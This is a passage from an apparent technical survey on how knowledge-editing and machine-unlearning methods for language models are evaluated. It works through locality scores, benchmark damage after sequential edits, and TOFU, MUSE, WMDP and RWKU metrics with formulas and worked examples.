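$$\text{Overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

$S_k$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens before the edit and $S_k^*$ those after it. Suppose the Darrieux edit has the following effect on the prompt about Montesquieu's native language (the figures are invented):

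| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Latin | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Occitan | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.40 |

French is still the most probable answer and still beats English, so the model passes both exact match and the comparison of candidates. The top-1 overlap is also 100 percent. But English has replaced Latin in second place, so the top-2 overlap is 50 percent, and the KL divergence is:

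$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.45}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.10}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.05}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.40}\approx 0.34$$

Users could notice this shift, because many programs pick words at random according to their probabilities. The model would then call Montesquieu a native English speaker 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

### Changing how strongly a method protects other knowledge

To see which scores respond to a known change, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* varied a setting in MEMIT. MEMIT chooses the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes:

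$$\sum_i\|(W+\Delta)k_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the keys $k_i$ of the edited facts produce their new values $v_i$. The second penalizes any change in the layer's output for the keys $k_j$ of other knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A larger $\lambda$ should therefore mean better locality. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as follows:

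| $\lambda$ | Comparison of two candidates | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The score from comparing candidates changes by less than 3 points, while top-1 overlap falls by 21 points. On ZsRE, the token-matching score rises from 38.5 percent before editing to 43.4 percent after editing at the usual setting, although the most probable first token has changed for 56 percent of the questions.

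These results are strong evidence against token matching and weaker evidence against comparing candidates. Comparing candidates still ranked the settings almost correctly on Llama-3. It ranked them perfectly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the score fell from 85.5 to 68.5 percent as protection weakened. How insensitive the comparison is depends on the model.

The new scores also count harmless changes. If a model used to begin its answer with "The actor" and now begins with "Hugo", its first token has changed but its answer may be the same. This probably happened on ZsRE, where exact matches rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent after editing, apparently because the model had learned the dataset's short format. An overlap of 44 percent therefore doesn't mean that 56 percent of the facts changed.

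The choice of score also affects how methods compare. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored almost the same when the evaluator compared candidates (87.2 and 87.7 percent), but AlphaEdit had lower top-1 overlap (71.2 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for MEMIT). AlphaEdit's null-space constraint is only approximate, so it doesn't fully protect other knowledge. WISE kept 97.7 percent of the top tokens, but its efficacy was only 18 percent. A method that changes little will score well on locality under any formula, so evaluators need to report efficacy alongside locality.

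The rankings of the ten methods were also more consistent across the two datasets with the new scores. The average rank correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the scores based on dataset answers. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Damage to general ability

Researchers run edited models on general benchmarks because short factual questions can't show whether a model can still do arithmetic or summarize a text. They measure retained utility after unlearning in much the same way. Hsueh and colleagues edited GPT-J 10 to 40 times and tested it on question answering, sentiment analysis, reasoning and summarization. Performance declined after 10 edits with ROME and after 10 to 20 with MEND, but remained stable after 40 with MEMIT. SERAC and GRACE didn't affect performance, perhaps because the test prompts were too different from the stored ZsRE edits to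 trigger them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made many more edits. One of their tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. PMET, one of the methods they tried, builds on MEMIT. Llama-2-7B's MMLU scores after successive CounterFact edits were, in percent:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
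| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | n/a | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | n/a | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so a score near 0 means the model no longer produces a usable answer. In one arithmetic problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30 percent fewer in its third than in its second. After 100 edits with PMET or MEND, the model still gave the correct total, 366. After 100 edits with MEMIT it answered 126, the figure for the third month alone, and with ROME it wrote "4. 4. 4. 4." After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models Li and colleagues tested returned empty or random text.

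A ruined model can score higher on some tests than it did before editing. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements, Llama-2-7B rose from 43 to 50 percent after 100 ROME edits, even though its MMLU score was almost 0 by then. The evaluation compares the probabilities of two options, so even a model that can't write an answer gets about half the questions right.

The good results for PMET and MEND call for some caution. PMET reduced Mistral-7B's score to zero after only 20 edits. MEND may preserve a model because its later edits have little effect. In the Mirage study, its efficacy was 0 percent after 1,000 successive edits. Li and colleagues did not measure efficacy, so we can't tell whether this explains their results for MEND. They also conclude that larger models resist damage better, but their results for the Pythia family of models don't show a clear trend.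 After 10 ROME edits, the model with 1 billion parameters still scored 25 percent on MMLU, while the one with 12 billion had dropped from 26 to 3 percent.

### Thousands of successive edits

More recent studies test models over much longer series of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) used all 20,877 edits in its CounterFact series and tracked performance on tasks like those in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods, performance fell to almost zero, typically within 4,000 edits. Longer individual edits can do harm sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), which edits passages of free text, two earlier methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three GLUE tasks to almost zero after 100 edits.

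The damage depends on how the edits are applied as well as how many there are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed after about 2,000 successive edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but still worked after 10,000 edits in a single batch. They attribute the difference to how much the weights can change. MEMIT computes each successive edit without accounting for earlier ones, and each can add a change of similar size, so the upper bound on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

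AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, which makes each new change smaller. If the $n$-th edit adds at most $1/n$ units, 1,000 edits add at most:

$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{1000}\approx 7.5$$

At a constant 1 unit per edit, the limit would be 1,000. When edits are made as a batch, the limit does not grow with the number of edits. Liu and colleagues derive an update that makes edits one at a time and produces the same weights as a batch edit, apart from rounding errors. Their limits describe the worst case and don't predict when a model will fail. The limit for AlphaEdit, for example, grows very slowly, but the model still broke down.

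Other work connects the damage to growing weights. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that locate-then-edit methods overfit the edited facts and make the edited matrix grow disproportionately. Their method, ENCORE, stops each optimization early and limits this growth. It made 10,000 successive edits without lowering performance on the tasks they tested. The method in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* avoided collapse over the whole series of CounterFact edits, but performance declined noticeably on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

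*EngramEdit* (2026), which edits stored representations of short word sequences, has a similar weakness. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six tasks, but its MRPC score fell more than the others. Evaluators should therefore report each task separately and include tests from outside GLUE, whose tasks mostly require choosing a label. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) adds MMLU, arithmetic and programming tests at several points during 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

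### Damage that benchmarks can miss

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, MMLU fell to about the level of guessing while edit success stayed at 100 percent and the neighbourhood test looked normal. AlphaEdit, for example, lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score from 63 to 28 percent. Editing researchers often define success by comparing two candidate answers, which a badly damaged model can apparently still rank correctly.

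Another of Anand's models passed the MMLU check as well. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, left Qwen's MMLU score exactly where it was when Anand used cautious settings. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted what it remembered about facts outside the edits, and measured which answer it preferred:

$$M=\log P(a_{\text{passage}}\mid q,c)-\log P(a_{\text{memory}}\mid q,c)$$

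Here $c$ is the passage, and a positive $M$ means the model favours the passage's answer over its own. When the passage was false, $M$ varied 36 percent less from fact to fact after the edits than before. The model's confidence also became worse at predicting whether it had chosen correctly. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect.

In a test with retrieved documents, the model's accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, so the drop would probably be smaller with ordinary search results. Another measure also showed damage, as the model's perplexity on text roughly tripled.

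## Measuring how well a model has forgotten

Unlearning has no target answer, so most metrics measure how much the model can still produce of the material it was meant to forget. This score should fall after unlearning, but how far it should fall is harder to decide, because even a reference model retrained without that material gets some answers partly right.

### Five measures and what zero means

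ROUGE is zero when the reply shares no words with the original answer, so a refusal or a string of random words scores close to zero. A model that doesn't know the answer usually scores higher. Maini and colleagues measured 0.44 for Phi-1.5 before training it on TOFU's fictitious author profiles and 0.87 after. For this model, complete forgetting should therefore lower the score from 0.87 to roughly 0.44. A further fall to zero would need an explanation other than forgetting.

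The probability a model gives the original answer never reaches exactly zero, and it has no natural chance level. It also varies between models that were never trained on the answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three reference models that differed only in their random seeds. When asked about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author absent from their training data, the models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30, 6 and 0.2 percent. An evaluator who compared an unlearned model with only one of them could mistake this random variation for a trace of the forgotten data.

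Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives an accuracy of about 25 percent. A score well below that is a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still recognize it. A score at chance is ambiguous, because the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may choose the first option every time because unlearning has damaged its ability to handle the format.

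To test verbatim reproduction, the evaluator gives the model the beginning of a text from the forget set and checks how closely the model's continuation matches the original. One version, extraction strength, measures the largest share of the text that the model can complete exactly when given everything before it. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Zero means that the model can't complete the answer however much of it is supplied. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared toolkit for testing unlearning, also includes exact memorization, the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier ones. This is teacher forcing again, so any fluent model will score above zero.

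The simplest membership inference attack uses a text's loss, which is usually lower if the text was in the model's training data. The evaluator pairs texts from the forget set with similar texts that were left out of training. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the share of pairs in which the forget text has the higher loss.

The ideal AUC is 0.5, which is chance, because it means that the loss doesn't separate the forget texts from the held-out texts. At an AUC of 0, every forget text has a lower loss than every held-out text, so an attacker can identify all the forget texts. An attacker can identify them just as easily at an AUC of 1, because their unusually high loss shows that somebody has tried to make the model forget them. This matters most when the presence of a text in the training data is itself private. For example, an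 attacker who can tell that a patient's record helped to train a model for diagnosing one disease has learned something about the patient's health.

If the held-out texts differ from the forget set in period or style, the AUC can deviate from 0.5 even for a model trained on neither. Dorna and colleagues therefore generated new held-out authors for TOFU with the same GPT-4 model and prompts that had produced the originals.

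### TOFU step by step

TOFU has no fixed passing score. It compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained without data on the authors to be forgotten. This comparison works only if the facts about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors can't be learned from any other source. In a trial run with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and used words such as "echoes" and "shadows" in many of their book titles. Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and supplied title words from a dataset of real books.

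For every question in the forget set, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre, for example, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and one wrong answer gives romance. The test uses a paraphrase because training raises the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

The truth ratio compares the wrong answers with the correct one:

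$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased correct answer and $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$ are the wrong ones. The exponents adjust for length. Suppose the model trained on Montenegro gives the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers an average of 0.12, so the ratio is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. The reference model, whose training data doesn't favor historical fiction as the answer, might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

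The evaluator calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. Write $F_U(x)$ for the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $x$, and $F_R(x)$ for the same share with the reference. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_U(x)-F_R(x)\right|$$

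With $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give for the p-value works out to approximately:

$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

This p-value, called the forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least as large as $D$ if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

Take a forget set of only five questions, with these invented ratios in ascending order:

| Model | Truth ratios |
|---|---|
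| Unlearned | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Retrained reference | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 |

The gap is largest at a ratio of 0.6. Four of the unlearned model's five ratios are at or below 0.6, compared with one of the reference model's five, so $D$ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The p-value is 2 × e^(−5 × 0.36), or about 0.33.

### What a high p-value means

A forget quality of 0.33 is well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the test finds no significant difference between the two models. Yet the unlearned model in the example still leans towards the correct answers, and each of its ratios is lower than the reference's ratio in the same position. Five questions are too few for the test to detect this gap. With 40 questions and the same gap, the p-value would be about 0.000001.

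A low p-value is evidence that two models differ. A high one means only that the test found no difference, either because there is none or because there were too few questions to reveal it. The size of the forget set therefore affects the score directly:

| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value if the gap is 0.1 | p-value if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.0007 |
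| 20 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.0000002 |

The 0.99 comes from a longer version of the formula, because the short one exceeds 1 when the gap is small. At the 0.05 threshold, the test misses any gap below about 0.30 with 40 questions and any gap below about 0.10 with 400, so scores for different numbers of authors are not comparable.

The method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 for forget quality when the forget set covered two authors. A gap of 0.1 would produce that score with two authors but would fail the test with 20. The method's replies are better evidence for it, because their ROUGE score on the larger forget sets was closer to the retrained model's than any other tested method's.

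A score above the threshold means that the test found no significant difference from the reference. Some researchers read this backwards. Lizzo and Heck set the threshold at 0.1 and describe methods that score above it as achieving statistically significant forgetting.

Even with a large forget set, the test can't show that two models are equal. It compares the overall distribution of the ratios without matching them by question, so a model could remember one author and get another badly wrong without changing the result. A damaged model may also pass. If a model that writes gibberish gives every answer a probability of 0.001, all its ratios are 1, which may be close to the reference model's ratios. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on a separate model utility score to catch it.

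Forget quality is still useful for detecting failure. When Maini and colleagues compared reference models that had left out different numbers of authors from training, the p-values on authors that neither model had seen were between 0.77 and 0.99. The original Llama-2-7B, compared with its reference on 20 authors, had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four methods they tested got above 0.05 even with two authors, a forget set small enough to make the test lenient. To argue that a model resembles the reference, an evaluator should also report the gap $D$ and compare it with the gap between two reference models trained with different random seeds.

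### Comparing whole distributions of answers

The truth ratio also depends on how the correct answer is worded. Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it forget two authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. With the usual paraphrases, the score improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score was −31.05.

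The model's replies support the worse score. When asked what the parents of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti did for a living, the unlearned model still gave the original answer word for word, saying that they were a florist and a game developer.

These numbers are weaker evidence against forget quality than they seem. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.000009, so anyone applying the 0.05 threshold would have correctly concluded that unlearning had failed. The score misleads only readers who take the rise from −20.73 as substantial progress. The figure of −31.05 is also doubtful, because with 40 ratios from each model the score can't fall below about −22.7, even if the two sets don't overlap at all. The replies leave little doubt about the direction of the change, but its size is uncertain.

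Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no prepared answers, called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). Both models answer each question 100 times, with words drawn at random according to their probabilities. The evaluator then calculates how probable each model finds its own answers and the other model's:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_R}\left[\log\frac{P_R(a\mid q)}{P_U(a\mid q)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_U}\left[\log\frac{P_U(a\mid q)}{P_R(a\mid q)}\right]$$

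$P_R$ is the reference model's probability, $P_U$ is the unlearned model's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers that one model generates. In theory, FADE is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. Suppose that "dermatologist" and "videographer" are the only possible answers about Hsiao's father. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the unlearned model gives 0.1 and 0.9, FADE is 0.75 + 0.55 = 1.30. Identical models would score 0.

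Reference models retrained with different seeds don't score exactly 0 against each other, so Cho and colleagues used the distance between them as a baseline. They tested five unlearning methods on forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors, and none came close to the baseline. Two of them, gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set, moved the model further from the reference as unlearning went on.

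When asked about Hsiao's father, the retrained models gave plausible professions, such as dermatologist or massage therapist. After gradient ascent, the model only repeated the word "narratives". A model trained to refuse sometimes answered that the subject was beyond its understanding and sometimes that the father was a civil engineer. The inverted hinge loss, which had nearly perfect forget quality with 20 authors, produced "the the the the". FADE detects this failure, which the p-value misses.

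FADE has no upper limit, and a few answers to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. A large value shows that the models differ but not how, so a model that remembers everything and a model that writes nonsense can both score badly. FADE also penalizes refusals, even where a developer wants them. Like forget quality, it covers only the questions that the evaluator asks, and it requires a retrained reference model.

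### MUSE and the trouble with zero

The MUSE benchmark uses two kinds of real text, BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. Its 7-billion-parameter base models hadn't seen these texts, so the researchers could train a reference model on the retain set alone. Three of the benchmark's six criteria concern forgetting. One is verbatim memorization, measured by giving the model the opening of a text and calculating ROUGE between its continuation and the real one. Another is knowledge memorization, the ROUGE score of the model's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote about the texts.

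The remaining criterion is privacy leakage, which compares the membership inference results of the unlearned and retrained models:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the AUC is 0.20 for the unlearned model and 0.50 for the retrained one, privacy leakage is −60 percent. A large negative value means that the unlearned model's loss on the forget texts is still low enough to suggest it was trained on them. If the value is large and positive, unlearning has raised that loss too much.

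The results on the news articles included the following:

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% |
| NPO kept close to the original on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% |

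The retrained model was not trained on these articles, but it still scores 20.8 on verbatim memorization and 33.1 on knowledge memorization, probably because news reports share many phrases and some of the answers are easy to guess. Gradient ascent and NPO score zero on both measures. MUSE counts these results as successes because it treats lower scores as better. On verbatim memorization, however, a score of zero is 20.8 points from the retrained model's score, while a score of 26.9 is only 6.1 points away.

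You can't identify a good result from any single column. Gradient ascent had almost no privacy leakage, but it scored zero on questions about the retain set, so the model was useless. When Lee and colleagues combined it with training on the retain set, the knowledge score came within about 2 points of the reference, but the AUC was close to 1, which means an attacker could have picked out nearly every article the model was supposed to have forgotten.

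The same problem appears in TOFU when researchers use measures for which less knowledge always means a better score. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures of memorization into a score on which 1 means the least knowledge. The retrained model scored 0.31. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, scored 0.97, but its privacy score was 0.003 out of 1, compared with 1 for the retrained model. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came closest to the retrained model on memorization, at 0.32, but ranking the methods by memorization score alone would put gradient difference far ahead of it.

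### WMDP and RWKU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Developers train an unlearning method on related papers and documents, then measure forgetting by the drop in accuracy on the questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used this procedure in November 2026, reporting accuracy on biology and cybersecurity for Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B.

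The hazardous biology papers used as a forget set don't include all the texts the original model learned the subject from. Nobody knows exactly which texts those were, so there is no model retrained without them for comparison. Researchers may aim for chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead, but a model trained without the hazardous papers would probably do better than chance, since ordinary biology is enough to rule out some of the answer options. Reducing accuracy to chance may be sensible for safety, but it is a different goal from reproducing a model that never saw the data.

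RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests whether a model has forgotten 200 famous people. *RWKU* (2024) lists 13,131 questions for this test: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 ordinary ones and 6,984 adversarial ones, which try to get around the unlearning. *RWKU* used common open models to filter the questions, keeping only those about knowledge that such models already have. The score is ROUGE, and a lower score means better forgetting (*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, 2024). The benchmark also includes membership inference attacks.

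Building a retrained reference model for RWKU would require removing every mention of a famous person from a commercial-scale model's training data and training the model again. Without that reference, an evaluator can't tell how many of the blanks a model could fill by guessing. A ROUGE score of 0.1 might reflect leftover knowledge of the person, or it might be lower than the score of a model that had never learned about them.

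*Position*, the 2026 paper on the scope of the term "machine unlearning", compares the four benchmarks on this point:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Measure of forgetting | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | p-value from truth ratios | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or Harry Potter books | ROUGE for verbatim text and for knowledge; privacy leakage | Yes, but only the formula for privacy leakage uses it |
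| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy | No |
| RWKU | Famous people | ROUGE on three kinds of question; membership inference | No |

TOFU tests how similar an unlearned model is to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, but not every study that uses the benchmark makes this comparison. *Position* cites later work that runs TOFU without the retrained model and judges forgetting only by whether the original answers disappear.

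### Versions and current scores

All four benchmarks date from 2024, and researchers now use them differently. The original repositories for TOFU and MUSE now direct users to OpenUnlearning. Its version of TOFU replaces Llama-2 and Phi-1.5 with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, because users had trouble with the older models. Dorna and colleagues also test with paraphrased questions, since the original benchmark reuses the questions from training.

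They changed the truth ratio as well. Their formula divides the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one, so a high value means that the model has retained the answer. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.12, the original ratio is 0.2 and the new one is 0.83. Dorna and colleagues also describe a third version, for comparisons with the reference, which divides the smaller probability by the larger. It gives 0.2 whether the correct answer is five times as probable as the wrong one or the reverse. A reported truth ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which formula it used.

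"Forget quality" has changed its meaning too. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses it for the percentage by which unlearning lowers a score from a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini. If the score falls from 80 to 20, forget quality is 75 percent. The score reflects the worst result over several versions of each question, so a method can't succeed by suppressing a single wording. This measure doesn't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

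Their results from June 2026 are for 20 TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten famous people from RWKU with Phi-3-Mini:

| Method | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| ATWU | 95.2% | 81.4% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 59.5% | 12.3% |
| NPO | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Gradient difference | 39.7% | 81.9% |

ATWU, the paper's own method, learns which words in a text carry the information to be forgotten. JensUn replaces the usual training losses with a measure of distance between probability distributions. It has the highest scores in both columns, but on TOFU it made the model's writing much more repetitive. Gradient difference comes last on TOFU and second on RWKU, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on the other, at least when the benchmarks are run on different models.

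These percentages are not comparable with p-values. A 98 in this table means that the judge found almost none of the original information in the replies, while the 0.99 from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* means that a test with 40 questions detected no difference between two models. Tuning also affects the scores. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU, a 2024 method that disturbs internal representations, reached 87.2 percent on TOFU after they carefully tuned its settings, ahead of several newer methods that earlier papers had ranked above it.

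## Measuring what the model kept, and weighing it against forgetting

A model that answers every question with "the the the" reveals nothing from the forget set, but it is useless. Evaluators therefore measure retained utility as well as forgetting. The tests resemble those for damage after an edit, but unlearning usually targets a whole person or subject, so it puts more of the surrounding knowledge at risk.

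### Layers of retained utility

TOFU measures retained utility with three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set: the other invented authors (the retain set), real authors, and general world facts. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 10 authors, ROUGE fell sharply on the retain set, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts. An evaluator who tested only world facts would have found hardly any damage.

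RWKU adds 11,379 questions about subjects close to the 200 famous people, along with tests of reasoning and truthfulness. For general ability, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists four common choices: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (plausible endings to everyday situations) and ARC (school science). Researchers mostly run these as multiple-choice tests, so they need another measure of whether the model can still write well, such as perplexity or MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates conversations out of 10.

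Averages over many subjects can hide severe local damage. *Position*, the 2024 critique of unlearning benchmarks, reprints these results for RMU, which disturbs internal representations, after it unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
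| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 |

The model lost one point on MMLU as a whole, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a large drop in one barely changes the average.

### TOFU's model utility

TOFU combines its results into a single score called model utility. On each of the three question sets, the evaluator calculates three scores between 0 and 1. One is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length on the retain set and expressed as a share of all the answer options on the other two. Another is ROUGE. The last is $\max(0, 1-R_{\text{truth}})$, which turns the truth ratio around so that a higher value means the model favours the correct answer. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores $s_1$ to $s_9$:

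$$\text{MU}=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}$$

If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, model utility is their harmonic mean, 9/(8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 9/20 = 0.45. The arithmetic mean would be 6.5/9, or 0.72. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that good scores elsewhere could not make up for a very low one. In this example, raising the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift model utility to 0.60, while raising the other eight to 1 would lift it only to 0.50.

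The same property makes the harmonic mean insensitive to other damage once one score is low. If the eight good scores all fall from 0.8 to 0.6, model utility drops only from 0.45 to 0.39, although the arithmetic mean drops from 0.72 to 0.54. Model utility also doesn't show which scores are low, because a model with nine scores of 0.45 gets 0.45 too. Even an undamaged model scores well below 1, since a truth ratio of 0.5 on one set contributes only 0.5. Model utility is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's score, and it is better to have the nine separate scores too.

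Researchers still use the measure. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), for example, reports it for six methods, using the OpenUnlearning toolkit. However, none of the nine scores tests reasoning or longer writing.

### Why two numbers often fail to rank two methods

Most unlearning methods have a setting that exchanges forgetting for utility. Li and colleagues, in their survey of unlearning, write the general training objective as:

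$$\min_\theta\;\left[-L_F(\theta)+\lambda L_R(\theta)\right]$$

$L_F$ and $L_R$ are the model's losses on the forget set and the retain set, and $\theta$ are its weights. A larger $\lambda$ better preserves performance on the retain set but usually weakens forgetting. The learning rate and the number of training passes have similar effects. Each method can therefore produce many pairs of forgetting and retention scores, and a published pair is only one of them.

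A researcher could also report quite different results for the same training run by stopping it earlier or later. In TOFU's original experiments, models put through refusal training or gradient difference first lost a lot of utility while forget quality improved, then regained some while forget quality declined.

One method is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Often neither method does. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, reports 0.781 for forget quality and 0.400 for model utility with gradient difference, and 0.722 and 0.454 with UNDIAL. Gradient difference forgets more but preserves less utility, so the choice depends on how much utility the user would give up for better forgetting.

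The benchmark also has an overall score, which includes robustness. Gradient difference and a third method, MIP-Editor, tie for the highest at 0.647. For MIP-Editor, this is the plain average of its scores for forget quality (0.717), utility (0.451) and robustness (0.773). In a plain average, a gain of 0.1 in forgetting offsets a loss of 0.1 in utility, which a developer with a working product might not accept.

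### Restoring utility before comparing

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid choosing an exchange rate by bringing all the models to about the same level of utility and then comparing only how much they have forgotten. They do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

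At $\alpha=0$ the mixed model is the original model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the unlearned one. The evaluator looks for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixed model keeps more than a fraction $\tau$ of the original model's score on the retain set, where $\tau$ is close to 1.

Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on the retain set and $\tau$ is 0.9, so the mixed model must stay above 0.72. Method A leaves scores of 0.30 on the retain set and 0.02 on the forget set, while method B leaves 0.60 and 0.15. Suppose also that A needs $\alpha=0.6$ to get back above 0.72, which raises its forget-set score to 0.35, and B needs $\alpha=0.85$, which raises its forget-set score to 0.20. B is then the better method at this level of utility because its forget-set score is lower.

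Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and retention by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of the answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. They prefer it to four other measures, including ROUGE and perplexity, because its scores changed most predictably when they tried to recover the forgotten information, for instance by training the model a little further.

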